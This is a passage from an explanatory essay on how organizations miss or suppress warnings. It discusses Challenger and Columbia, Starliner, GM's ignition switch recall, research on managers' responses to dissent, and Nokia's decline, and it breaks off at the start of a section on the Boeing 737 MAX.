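A slide that clearly stated the uncertainty would have strengthened the case for images, though it might not have saved the crew. Many people at NASA did not believe that light foam could break the hard panels on the wing's front edge. Some still doubted it until July 2003, when investigators fired a piece of foam at a real panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. The Board concluded that if NASA had learned of the damage early in the flight, it might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew.

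Vaughan advised the Board, which used her term in its report, so its conclusions are not an independent test of her theory. The events are better evidence than the report's wording, because NASA had again flown repeatedly with a problem that its own rules did not allow, this time with different hardware and mostly different people.

### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who studies an accident knows which warning to look for. Boisjoly's memo stands out because a joint failed. If an engine had destroyed Challenger instead, investigators would have searched the files for memos about engines. *The Challenger Accident* similarly argues that investigators "tended to read history backwards" and ignored the successful tests.

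The objection is partly right. By 2003, the shuttle program had more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and nearly all of those parts worked on every flight. Even the O-ring warnings looked less definite at the time. In mid-January 1986, Thiokol's own seal team presented its long-term plans without saying that the existing joints were too dangerous to fly. To know how well engineers' warnings predict disaster, a researcher would have to collect equally serious warnings about parts that never failed. Challenger and Columbia can show how managers come to discount a warning, but not how often they are right to do so.

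Some criticisms remain valid because they don't depend on knowing the outcome. Damage to the 51-B O-ring exceeded the maximum set by Thiokol's model, which was a reason to distrust the model whether or not a joint ever failed. Launching far outside the range of past experience and relying on tests with foam pieces 640 times too small were also open to criticism regardless of the outcome.

Managers can also judge a warning by what they would lose by acting on it. Suppose losing a shuttle and its crew is 10,000 times as bad as a day's delay. Then it is worth waiting a day for warmer weather if the cold raises the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 10,000, so the engineers would not have needed to prove that the joint would probably fail. But if engineers raise 20 such concerns before every launch and each would take a day to address, NASA can't delay for all of them. It had already postponed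 Challenger's launch several times. The requests for images of Columbia were easier to grant because they would not have delayed anything.

### What NASA changed, and what came back

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint so it could no longer open in the same way, and added a third O-ring and heaters. It also created a safety office at headquarters. The Columbia investigators found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding and had little influence during Columbia's last flight.

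After Columbia, NASA removed the foam from the part of the tank that had shed it, had crews inspect the wings in orbit, and gave some engineers technical authority independent of the shuttle program. NASA had once treated foam loss as a routine repair issue, but when a large piece came off another part of the tank in July 2005, NASA stopped flights for nearly a year, even though the foam missed the shuttle.

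Some of the old problems returned with Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, several thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. Thrusters had also failed on an earlier uncrewed flight. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigators of previous problems had often stopped before finding the cause or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly," Aerospace America reported.

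In February 2026, NASA released an investigation report based partly on 66 interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes its finding that some staff at NASA and Boeing presented data so optimistically that interviewees took it for lobbying, which discouraged dissent. One compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill." Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. These are some interviewees' impressions of tense meetings, but they closely resemble what Lund and Boisjoly described forty years earlier.

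The investigators also described pressure from outside the meetings. NASA acknowledged that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) quotes Isaacman as saying that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue."

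Classification mattered again, because NASA did not declare the flight a mishap while the capsule was in orbit. Its outside safety panel argued that this confused decisions about how to bring the crew home, since a declaration would have made clear who had authority to decide. The more cautious side did prevail, after meetings that one participant called "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in," and NASA brought the capsule back empty in September 2024. It gave the flight its most serious mishap rating only when it later released the report.

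## Problems divided among departments and kept off the record: the GM ignition switch

In 2014, General Motors recalled 2.59 million small cars, according to Bloomberg (2015), because the ignition key could slip out of position during driving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. GM had received complaints about the key for about ten years. The shuttle engineers had recognized a burned O-ring as a danger before they normalized it. At GM, most of the engineers who studied the switch considered it an inconvenience, and people who knew it was dangerous worked in other departments.

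Much of what is known comes from two investigations. GM's board and chief executive commissioned the first from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, who wrote the *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (2014). The second ended with a deferred prosecution agreement, in which GM admitted to the statement of facts included in the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

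### How the switch failed

A spring-loaded plunger inside the switch held the key in the "run" position. GM specified that turning the key to "accessory" should take at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque, about what a 150-gram apple exerts when hung from the end of a ten-centimeter horizontal lever. The switches GM installed took less torque to turn, so a heavy key ring, a pothole or the driver's knee could move the key. The engine then shut off, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

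### From the first tests to the recall

In 2001 and early 2002, early versions of the switch repeatedly failed the supplier's tests. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge, did not want to delay production or harm the part's electrical performance, so he told the supplier to carry on. He said he was "tired of the switch from hell." GM put it into the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004. Fortune (2014) reports Valukas's finding that DeGiorgio told nobody the switch was below specification. According to the Justice Department, however, certain engineers knew before production that the key slipped, and an internal report in July 2001 noted the weak plunger.

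Customers, journalists and GM's own test drivers soon had cars stall on them. In November 2004, engineers opened the first of six inquiries into possible design changes, and closed it four months later without doing anything. In June 2005, two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found they could switch it off with a knee. GM told the press this was not a safety issue. It also sent dealers a bulletin about a small insert that made the key harder to turn by accident.

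In April 2006, DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for new cars but, against GM's usual practice, kept the old part number. Nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them, and GM's investigators later spent years wondering why airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones with what looked like the same switch. Ditlow (2014), director of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, argued that the unchanged number also misled the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. If half the cars on the road have the stronger switch, the complaint rate for that part number falls by half, even though the cars with the old switch are as dangerous as before.

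People outside GM connected the switch to the airbags first. A Wisconsin police officer examined a Cobalt in which two teenagers had died, and wrote in February 2007 that the key appeared to have been in the accessory position, which kept the airbags from inflating. Researchers at Indiana University suggested the same explanation that April, citing GM's own bulletin. A GM lawyer forwarded their study to the company's safety investigators in July 2012.

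By then GM had found the answer itself. That spring, its engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault, and one of them noticed how easily the key turned in a wrecked Cobalt. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales used to weigh fish, so they could measure the force. Measurements with better equipment confirmed the result in May 2012. GM was legally required to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days, but it took about 20 months.

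GM spent much of that time trying to explain why only the older cars failed. DeGiorgio denied making any relevant change when GM's investigator asked him. He denied it again under oath in April 2013, when a lawyer for the family of a woman who had died in Georgia showed him X-rays of an old and a new switch. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. He has said that he told his boss and another supervisor, and that they advised him to leave it to the legal department. In June, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees and the airbag did not inflate. GM entered the defect into its formal recall process in November and decided on January 31, 2014, to issue a recall.

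The news took about twelve years to reach the top:

| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ray DeGiorgio | The switch was below specification | Early 2002 |
| Two GM safety executives | A driver's knee could turn the key | June 2005 |
| GM lawyers handling airbag claims | Several failures involved an "anomaly" in the switch | Early 2011 |
| GM's safety director and safety lawyer | The switch was the likely cause | Spring 2012 |
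| A vice president whom the safety lawyer asked for help | The switch was the likely cause | May 2012 |
| Mary Barra, head of product development and then chief executive | The Cobalt had some problem that colleagues were studying | December 2013 |
| Michael Millikin, general counsel | Families were suing over the Cobalt | January 2014 |
| Mary Barra | The problem was the ignition switch | January 31, 2014 |
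| NHTSA | The switch was a safety defect | February 7, 2014 |

Barra gave her dates under oath at a hearing that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published as *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). The date for Millikin comes from the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS, 2014), which also reported that Rick Wagoner, a former chief executive, did not recall a relevant slide. *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) reported an anonymous source's claim that directors never received the internal reports on the switch. Shareholders later sued the directors.

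GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). GM paid $900 million to settle the criminal case, and prosecutors charged no individuals. It had already paid NHTSA $35 million, the most the law allowed.

### A label that set the urgency

In his interviews, Valukas repeatedly heard two rules that seemed to contradict each other. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) quotes them as "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything." An employee could follow both, as long as somebody had decided which problems were about safety. The engineers decided that the switch was about "customer convenience," so each repair needed what they called "an acceptable business case." They rejected a change to the key that would have cost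 less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the stalls. At that price, new keys for every car GM later recalled would have cost under $2.6 million, not counting distribution.

The invented heater company made the same kind of choice when its committee filed a stuck safety switch under durability. GM's engineers chose their label because they thought a driver could still steer a stalled car, though with more effort, and they did not know that the stall also disabled the airbags. Some of their colleagues had understood by 2001 that the airbags would lose power with the key in that position. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance disagreed with the label for a reason that did not depend on the airbags. He thought that losing power steering and power brakes was dangerous in itself and that GM should fix the switch whatever it cost, but the others did not accept his view.

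GM later agreed with him about a different part. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was in itself a safety defect. The ignition switch caused the same loss and others, but nobody reclassified it as a safety defect. The woman in Georgia died nine days after the recall.

It is hard to tell whether the engineers chose the label before considering cost or whether cost influenced the label. Valukas concluded that they honestly misjudged the problem and therefore treated cost as relevant, though he could not rule out that cost-cutting had played a part. Jennings and Trautman argue that financial pressure leads people to underestimate risks without noticing. An engineer who knows there is no budget for improvements has reason to hope that a fault is minor. Such an engineer would write the same memo as one who had simply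 made a mistake, so the records can't show which happened.

The label also affects how many deaths people attribute to the switch. GM acknowledged 15, but it counted only crashes in which the switch may have kept a front airbag from inflating. The Georgia case was about lost power steering, so it seems to fall outside that definition.

### Responsibility that nobody held

GM employees had names for two of their habits. In the "GM nod," everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute," people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the problem was someone else's. *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, quotes Valukas as writing that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify a decision-maker.

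At least one of the committees brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that somebody would notice if a fault in one system affected another. In March 2005 it received a presentation on the stalling Cobalts with two "Best Solutions," neither of which improved the switch. A committee like this works only if the person who knows about airbags realizes that a discussion about keys is relevant to them.

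A recall had to pass through several more groups. Investigators presented a suspected defect at a weekly review. If the reviewers thought it might involve safety, one team worked out the practical details, a committee made a recommendation, and three vice presidents decided. The switch did not get past the weekly review in 2005 or 2007. From the spring of 2012, those handling it met "offline," outside the formal process, because they wanted a repair, enough parts and a full explanation before they told anyone. As a result, the three vice presidents did not take it up until December 2013.

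GM's lawyers and engineers also waited for each other. In July 2012, a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. They said the engineers were still working on a solution, and the new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done its part. In May 2013, a lawyer hired an outside expert to study the switch, and GM's investigator understood that he should pause his own work until the expert finished.

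This resembles the bystander effect that Hussain and colleagues found in employees who knew of a shared problem, except that people at GM did raise the problem. Each of them could then feel that it was being handled. The habit was old. Ross Perot, who sat on GM's board in the 1980s, said that when someone at GM saw a snake, "the first thing you do is go hire a consultant on snakes."

### Keeping problems out of writing

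Some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. A 2008 training presentation listed words that engineers should keep out of their reports, including "defect," "safety" and "Challenger."

GM had learned to fear its own documents. In a 1973 memo, GM engineer Edward Ivey valued a human life at $200,000 and calculated that deaths from fuel fires cost the company $2.40 a car. A company lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that Ivey's documents could be among the most damaging GM might ever have to produce in a lawsuit. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen such evidence awarded six burn victims $4.9 billion, which the courts later cut to about $1.2 billion. It is reasonable to ask engineers to write carefully, since a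 lawyer can make an offhand "deathtrap" sound like a considered judgment, but careful wording can also hide a problem from colleagues.

The clearest example is the 2005 bulletin to dealers. An earlier notice had warned that the engine might "stall." The manager in charge of the bulletin's wording knew customers would use that word, but had it left out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched GM's system for "stall" would therefore not find the bulletin. Over the next nine years, about 430 customers received the insert for their key. By March 2014, GM had recalled about 2.2 million cars in the United States.

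Missing records also make it harder to find out who knew what. If nobody took notes at a meeting, an investigator years later has only the memories of people who may lose their jobs over what they say.

### Settlements too small for the general counsel

GM's lawyers were among the first to see a pattern, because they dealt with one crash after another in which the airbags had failed. In 2011 the lawyer responsible for these claims worried that safety investigators were neglecting the problem, and colleagues took the unusual step of arranging a meeting with the investigators. Outside lawyers also warned that juries might award punitive damages. In July 2013 they urged GM to settle the Georgia case because the family could argue that the company "essentially has done nothing to correct the problem for the last nine years."

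Millikin, the head of the department, apparently heard none of this. Lawyers below him could settle cases up to a certain amount without his approval, and WSWS reported that they agreed to the $5 million Georgia settlement themselves. Such a limit saves an executive from reviewing minor claims. But it selects cases by their individual size, and a defect shows up as a pattern across cases. Under a $5 million limit, for example, the general counsel would have to approve a single $6 million settlement over a warehouse fire, but not twenty $2 million settlements over deaths caused by the same faulty part, which would total $40 million.

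Valukas told Congress he had found no sign that lawyers settled cases to prevent a recall. Even without that intent, every settlement ended a lawsuit in which the other side was looking for the cause, and a lawsuit finally exposed the changed switch. ACC Docket, a journal for company lawyers, suggests that the pattern also went unreported to senior lawyers because junior lawyers tend to stay within the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain of a problem. A limit based on the kind of harm, such as any death, or on repeated claims about one part, would have brought the Cobalt cases to Millikin sooner.

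### Whether the report cleared the executives too readily

Valukas found that Barra and Millikin had not known about the defect and that nobody had deliberately covered it up. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called this "an elaborate whitewash." It objected that Valukas had interviewed nobody about why GM chose the weaker of two available plungers in 2001, and had set aside 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA. It also noted that GM had lost a court case in 1976 over whether a stalling car is dangerous. In a later letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused him of omitting evidence that GM's top managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect.

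Critics also questioned Valukas's independence. His law firm, Jenner & Block, had worked for GM on its 2009 bankruptcy and its 2010 return to the stock market. He was one of GM's lawyers when it settled the criminal case in 2015.

In reply, Valukas told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses, collected 41 million documents, including the hard drives of top executives, and checked what employees said against the records (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). He told the House that he had invited the victims' main lawyers to talk to him and that none had answered. The report described the 2,004 claims as routine filings outside its focus.

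The Justice Department's later findings only partly support him. Prosecutors traced knowledge of the defect as far as GM's safety director and safety lawyer, and did not state in their statement of facts that Barra or Millikin knew of it before the end of 2013. But GM admitted that its employees had concealed the defect from NHTSA for about 20 months, while giving the agency presentations about how quickly GM dealt with safety problems. This is hard to reconcile with a finding of no deliberate cover-up, even if those involved told themselves they were only waiting for a complete answer.

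Representative Diana DeGette raised a different objection at the House hearing, saying that even if the executives had not known, this did not absolve them. Barra had been in charge of product development since 2011, and a senior engineer working on the airbag problem in 2012 reported to her for part of that time without mentioning it. Senior executives decide which committees exist, what reaches them and which settlements they review. One can believe Valukas's account of what the executives knew and still hold them responsible for the arrangements that kept them from knowing more.

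### What GM changed

Fifteen employees lost their jobs, including a vice president and a senior lawyer, and GM disciplined five others. It moved safety decisions to a higher level, appointed a vice president for vehicle safety and added 35 investigators. It also started a program called Speak Up for Safety, which encourages employees to report possible dangers and recognizes those who do. The agreement with the Justice Department added an outside monitor for three years. The monitor's duties included checking whether information from lawsuits reached the people who decide on recalls.

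The simplest change was in how GM classified stalls. Barra told Congress that the company now treated a stall as a safety issue if a defect in the car had caused it. The change quickly led GM to act on an old warning about the Chevrolet Impala, which it recalled in June 2014. In October 2005, an employee driving an Impala home had hit a pothole, and the engine cut out at 45 miles an hour with another car close behind. She wrote to colleagues that it was "a serious safety problem" and added, "I'm thinking big recall." She also suggested a stronger switch.

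By then GM had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles. The recalls are evidence that GM was clearing old problems while Congress watched, but they reveal little about whether employees had become more willing to report new ones. The early evidence on that is anecdotal and mixed. One employee had told Valukas that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he thought his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. Barra said the employee was now raising concerns and that GM was investigating them. But DeGette said a source close to the company had told her that the dismissals had made people more afraid for their jobs. Firing those who knew about a problem and did nothing may encourage others to act on what they know, but it may also lead them to avoid learning about problems.

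## Leaders who discourage bad news: research on managers, and the case of Nokia

The GM employee who thought his predecessor lost the job for pushing too hard on safety was guessing how managers treat critics. Researchers have tested such guesses by comparing how managers rate employees who challenge them and those who don't, and by measuring how much powerful people change their minds when given better information.

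### Ratings for people who challenge the boss

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends it. When Ines reports that a safety switch stuck during a weekend test, she is using challenging voice, because she is challenging the official eight-hour test. A colleague who tells the committee that eight hours has always been enough is using supportive voice.

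Burris first studied 281 restaurants, where managers gave better ratings to employees who supported existing practice and more often rated those who challenged it as poor performers, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. That could mean managers dislike challenges, or that weaker employees complain more. So Burris also ran an experiment in which 45 MBA students and working professionals played managers and read about an employee who was either a challenger or a supporter. The participants judged challengers less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs, and were less willing to adopt their ideas. In a second experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates decided how to supply a small bookstore chain's new music department. Challengers again received lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

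Students deciding about a bookstore have little at stake, and a real manager may be grateful for an objection that prevents a recall. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* notes that earlier research had also found that speaking up can benefit employees. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of research on what happens after people speak up, adds that scholars use "endorsement" for several different reactions by managers. This makes results hard to compare, since a manager can praise an idea and never act on it.

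The same review suggests that warnings are riskier than proposals, because a manager who feels defensive may not notice that the employee means well. If the manager rejects a suggestion because he feels threatened, colleagues may also think less of the person who made it.

A good relationship with the boss may not solve this. In a study described in the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships*, researchers did not find that employees who felt close to their leaders raised more challenging concerns, or that leaders were more receptive to employees they felt close to. They had expected both.

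Fast, Burris and Bartel found in 2014 that managers who doubted their own competence sought less input from employees and welcomed it less. Such managers may take a suggestion as evidence that they can't do their jobs.

### Power and confidence

Too much confidence can also stop managers from listening. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), by See, Morrison and colleagues, argues that power makes people surer of their own judgment, so they see less need for anyone else's. Ignoring advice can make a boss's judgment less accurate even when the adviser knows no more than the boss. Suppose a project will take 16 months, the boss guesses 10 and an engineer guesses 20. The boss is wrong by six months and the engineer by four, but the average of their guesses, 15, is wrong by only one.

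In their first study, 208 people about to start business school rated their own power at work, and about four coworkers per person rated how open that person was to other people's opinions. Those who rated themselves more powerful were rated slightly less open. After the researchers accounted for gender, how long the coworkers had worked with the person and whether they thought the person was a good leader, someone at the top of the power scale scored about a quarter of a point lower on the six-point openness scale than someone at the bottom. Without those adjustments, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

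The second study measured behavior directly. Sixty-three undergraduates estimated the tuition at seven American universities, then saw estimates that they believed came from another student. These were in fact the true figures, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

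The average weight was 0.45, so a typical student who had guessed $20,000 and then saw $30,000 would have settled on $24,500. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how powerful students generally felt, the weight was about 0.06 lower, which would make the final answer in this example $600 less accurate. Students who felt powerful were also more confident in their first answers, which largely accounted for the lower weight.

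Neither study can show that power caused people to ignore advice, since people who trust their own judgment may be more likely to gain power. See and colleagues therefore manipulated power in two further experiments and again found that it reduced advice taking. In the second, people with more power also gave less accurate final answers. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a critical review, warns that participants in many experiments on power's harmful effects may have worked out what the researchers expected and behaved accordingly.

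The findings that self-doubt and confidence both make managers listen less are compatible, because the two studies concern different beliefs. A manager can be sure that a product will be ready in June and still worry that he isn't up to his job. He then has two reasons to ignore an engineer who says it won't be ready until September: he thinks she is wrong, and he would find it humiliating if she were right.

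### Leaders several levels up

An employee may be afraid of a leader she has never spoken to. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), by James Detert and Linda Treviño, draws on 89 interviews at a multinational technology company. The interviews covered two manufacturing units and two research units that had given very different answers to a company survey on speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up was risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

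According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, employees cited futility about 1.8 times as often as fear when they talked about their immediate boss, whom they expected to be unable to act. With higher leaders, fear was more common, and employees who thought speaking up was futile expected indifference. Much of the fear came from deference to authority in general, so a senior leader who behaves just like an approachable supervisor may still frighten people.

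Senior leaders influenced employees through the stories told about them, the policies they set and direct contact when they came to gather information or solve a problem. The most important leaders were those with the power to settle a unit's main uncertainties, who were plant directors in manufacturing and divisional leaders in research. These interviews can show where employees place the blame, but not how much more they would have said under different leaders.

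### What Nokia's top managers knew

In 2007, Nokia sold 49% of the world's smartphones and Apple sold 3%. By 2010, Nokia's share had fallen to 34% and Apple's had risen to 16%. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, the management scholars Vuori and Huy (2016) tried to explain the decline through 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They studied the years 2005 to 2010 and held the interviews between November 2012 and February 2014. Their "middle managers" ranged from two levels below the chief executive to one level above the engineers, so some were senior vice presidents.

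Nokia's leaders had fairly good specifications for the iPhone about a year before it came out. When a middle manager pointed out in a market review that Nokia had no touch screens, the chief executive, Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, forwarded the message to his subordinates with the words "Please take action on this." Another manager recalled that Kallasvuo raised touch screens at every executive meeting.

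That warning reached the top quickly, perhaps because it was mostly about Apple. News about Nokia's own software reached the top much less easily. Most of Nokia's smartphones ran on Symbian, an operating system that developers inside and outside the company found difficult to work with. Nokia was developing a replacement, later named MeeGo, but that would take years.

Nokia's top managers were afraid of competitors and investors. One said his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would use software based on Apple's computer operating system. Another said an executive who missed quarterly targets would soon lose the job. They hid much of this fear from their own staff. One said he could not admit publicly that Symbian was no good, because sales would suffer and employees had to believe in it. In February 2007, Kallasvuo said that nothing Apple had shown so far required Nokia to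 change its thinking.

Many middle managers believed the reassurance. Several dismissed the iPhone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile data technology of the time. They compared competitors' current products with Nokia's planned ones, which naturally looked better. So Nokia's top managers did not know how bad their software was, and many of the people making it were unaware of how urgently the company needed something better.

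### Promises that nobody could keep

Middle managers were afraid too, but mainly of people inside Nokia. Interviewees said Jorma Ollila, chief executive until 2006 and chairman until 2012, shouted at people in front of their colleagues. Another executive reportedly pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganizations, in which people had to reapply for their jobs, made disagreement seem more dangerous. Finland had few other technology companies of Nokia's standing, so a manager who lost his position might have had to emigrate to find one as good. When one middle manager suggested criticizing a top manager's decision, a colleague replied that he himself didn't have the courage, because he had a family and small children.

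In this atmosphere, top managers demanded new phones quickly. One admitted that the pressure they put on the Symbian organization was "insane." A software executive told them he could not deliver so many phones in time, and he lost some of his responsibilities. He said this happened because there was always "some lunatic" who promised to do it all.

Choosing people by their promises makes plans too optimistic even if nobody lies. Suppose a job will take 12 months, and three managers honestly estimate 8, 12 and 16 months, which is right on average. An executive who gives the job to whoever promises the earliest date will expect it in 8 months, and the manager who said 16 will learn to give a shorter estimate next time.

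Once the work had started, managers hid delays. One software unit knew it would be late but waited for another unit to admit a delay first, so that it could ask for six more weeks without taking the blame. A middle manager recalled that a supervisor had him move the points on a chart to make progress look better before executives saw it. Some people stayed silent even though they knew it would be worse for them later, which one of them compared to putting off a visit to the dentist.

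The executives had little means of checking the reports. The top management team included no software engineers, and according to Ollila, both he and Kallasvuo admitted they weren't software experts. A specialist could have seen from a prototype how much work remained. The executives also wanted to believe the reports. One said the alternative, buying the software elsewhere and becoming a pure hardware manufacturer, seemed "horrible."

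Another top manager described how overly optimistic completion estimates prevented long-term software repairs. Products came out one or two years late, but in every conversation they were said to be only a month or two from completion. A six-month software overhaul looks like a serious delay when a phone is supposedly two months from completion, but if the phone is really 18 months away, there may be time to finish the overhaul before launch. Nokia's leaders therefore kept turning down the repairs. Meanwhile, with 40 to 50 product programs a year, developers kept adding code for individual phones to an old system, making it harder to maintain and repair.

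Executives then saw that the phones were late and pressed even harder, which gave middle managers more reason to hide the next delay. Nokia's first touch-screen phone, the 5800, sold well in 2008 but was about a year and a half late. One top manager called the N97, which was meant to beat the iPhone in 2009, a "total fiasco", and another said its failure came as a surprise. Nokia was already replacing Kallasvuo when it launched the N8, a year late, in 2010. His successor agreed in February 2011 to use Microsoft's software, and Microsoft later bought the phone business.

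A few middle managers did speak frankly, usually because their wealth or reputation gave them less to lose. One had earned millions of euros and was known for confronting his superiors. Another interviewee said he ended up "completely sidelined." Reducing middle managers' fear would not have been enough if executives still preferred people who reassured them.

Vuori and Huy compare Nokia with Apple, where Steve Jobs also frightened people. According to his biographer, Jobs spent part of every day for six months helping to refine the iPhone's display, so employees would have had trouble misleading him about it. If the comparison is fair, a leader's technical knowledge can limit how much fear distorts what employees report. But the comparison rests on a single exceptional executive, and few leaders can judge every technology their company uses.

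### How well the account holds up

Everyone Vuori and Huy interviewed knew that Nokia had failed, and an explanation based on fear suited both middle and top managers. Middle managers could say they had been too frightened to tell the truth, and top managers could say their subordinates had misled them. Even so, some admissions were against the speaker's interest. One top manager, for example, called the pressure he had put on others insane.

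Vuori and Huy checked their account in several ways. They asked people at different levels about the same events, requested specific incidents instead of general impressions, and compared the answers with documents from the time. In 2007, well before the collapse, a Finnish newspaper had run the headline "Fear is driving Nokians to unionize." Of 23 interviewees who saw the finished explanation, 21 agreed with it. The researchers also sent a summary to 331 people who had been managers at Nokia in those years and particularly invited disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings. This is limited support, because the other 294 did not reply and people who lived through a famous failure may come to share a story about it.

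The interviews are stronger evidence that managers exaggerated their progress than that they did so out of fear. Vuori and Huy asked some of them whether they had acted out of calculated self-interest or emotion, and fear is the more flattering answer. One described winning resources as "sales work," in which a manager made top managers an offer they couldn't refuse. This sounds more like ambition than fear. A leader who stops shouting will frighten people less, but ambitious managers will still promise too much if she gives the money to whoever promises most.

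It is even harder to tell how much the misleading reports harmed Nokia. Vuori and Huy don't claim that fear was the only cause of Nokia's decline, and in *The Lessons of Nokia*, a short article on the same research, they acknowledge that others blame software or complacency. Scholars including Doz and Wilson, in their book *Ringtone*, and Laamanen, Lamberg and Vaara, in a 2016 article, give more weight to software architecture, organizational structure and the economics of platforms. Developers prefer to write applications for phones that many people own, and customers prefer phones with many applications, so a system that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Apple and Google opened their application stores in 2008. Outside developers, who had no reason to fear Nokia's executives, could write for the iPhone instead if they found Symbian difficult.

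Other phone makers also lost market share between 2007 and 2010. Motorola's share of all mobile phones sold fell from 14% to 2% and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%, while Nokia's fell from 38% to 29%. Unless managers at all three companies were similarly frightened, something else was hurting established manufacturers. Samsung, which adopted Google's Android system, gained share over the same period.

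Honest reports could still have helped Nokia by showing its leaders sooner that they couldn't repair Symbian in time. They might then have bought software from another company in 2008 instead of 2011, or launched fewer phones to give the developers time to rebuild the system. Whether either choice would have saved the phone business is uncertain. Nokia left the market even after it started buying software from Microsoft in 2011.

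### What a different board did

Ollila had chaired the board since 1999, so anyone who warned it about the climate he had helped to create would have been warning a group he led. Risto Siilasmaa, who joined the board in 2008 and succeeded Ollila as chairman in 2012, later wrote in a memoir that the directors had talked too little about why Nokia was falling behind.

In a later study, *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (2022), Vuori and Huy followed Nokia from 2007 to 2013, as it moved from mobile phones to telecommunications networks. They argue that other groups in the organization helped top managers control their first emotional reactions to strategic options. According to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), an account of the research based on 120 interviews, the board helped by enforcing new rules of conversation with top managers, which increased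 trust. It also asked for many strategic options instead of a single plan, so that managers would be less attached to the existing plan, and encouraged them to look at data that conflicted with their gut feelings.

Asking for several options can make bad news easier to deliver. A manager who reports a flaw in a company's only plan threatens everybody who works on it, but if the company is comparing five plans, knowing about the flaw helps it choose. Asking for options helps only until the company chooses, and even before then, a manager whose job depends on one of the plans still has a reason to hide its flaws.

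The later study can't show how much the new habits contributed to Nokia's recovery, because the company changed its chief executive, chairman and main business within a few years, and by then its falling market share had made much of the bad news public. The new habits concerned conversations between directors and top managers. A board can talk frankly with its executives and still be misinformed if the people below them keep moving the points on the chart.

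## Boards that are not told: the Boeing 737 MAX, Theranos and the duty of oversight

Directors learn about their company largely from its executives, so they can miss a warning either because the executives never heard it or because the executives kept it from them. Suppose the heater company's quarterly board papers list October as the month the new model will go on sale. If nobody has told the chief executive about the three stuck safety switches, she is as mistaken as the directors, but if Ines has told her and she sends out the papers anyway, only the directors are mistaken.

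The remedies also differ, because any new way of reporting a fault helps a chief executive who doesn't know about it, but one who is hiding the fault can use the same reports to find out who is talking about it. In that case the directors need information that she doesn't control. After a disaster it is often hard to tell whether the chief executive knew, because one who hid the problem has a strong motive to say that nobody told her.

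### What Boeing's staff knew about MCAS

In 2011, Boeing decided to fit its 737 with larger, more efficient engines to compete with a new Airbus. The engines' position tended to tilt the nose up, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights that crashed, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

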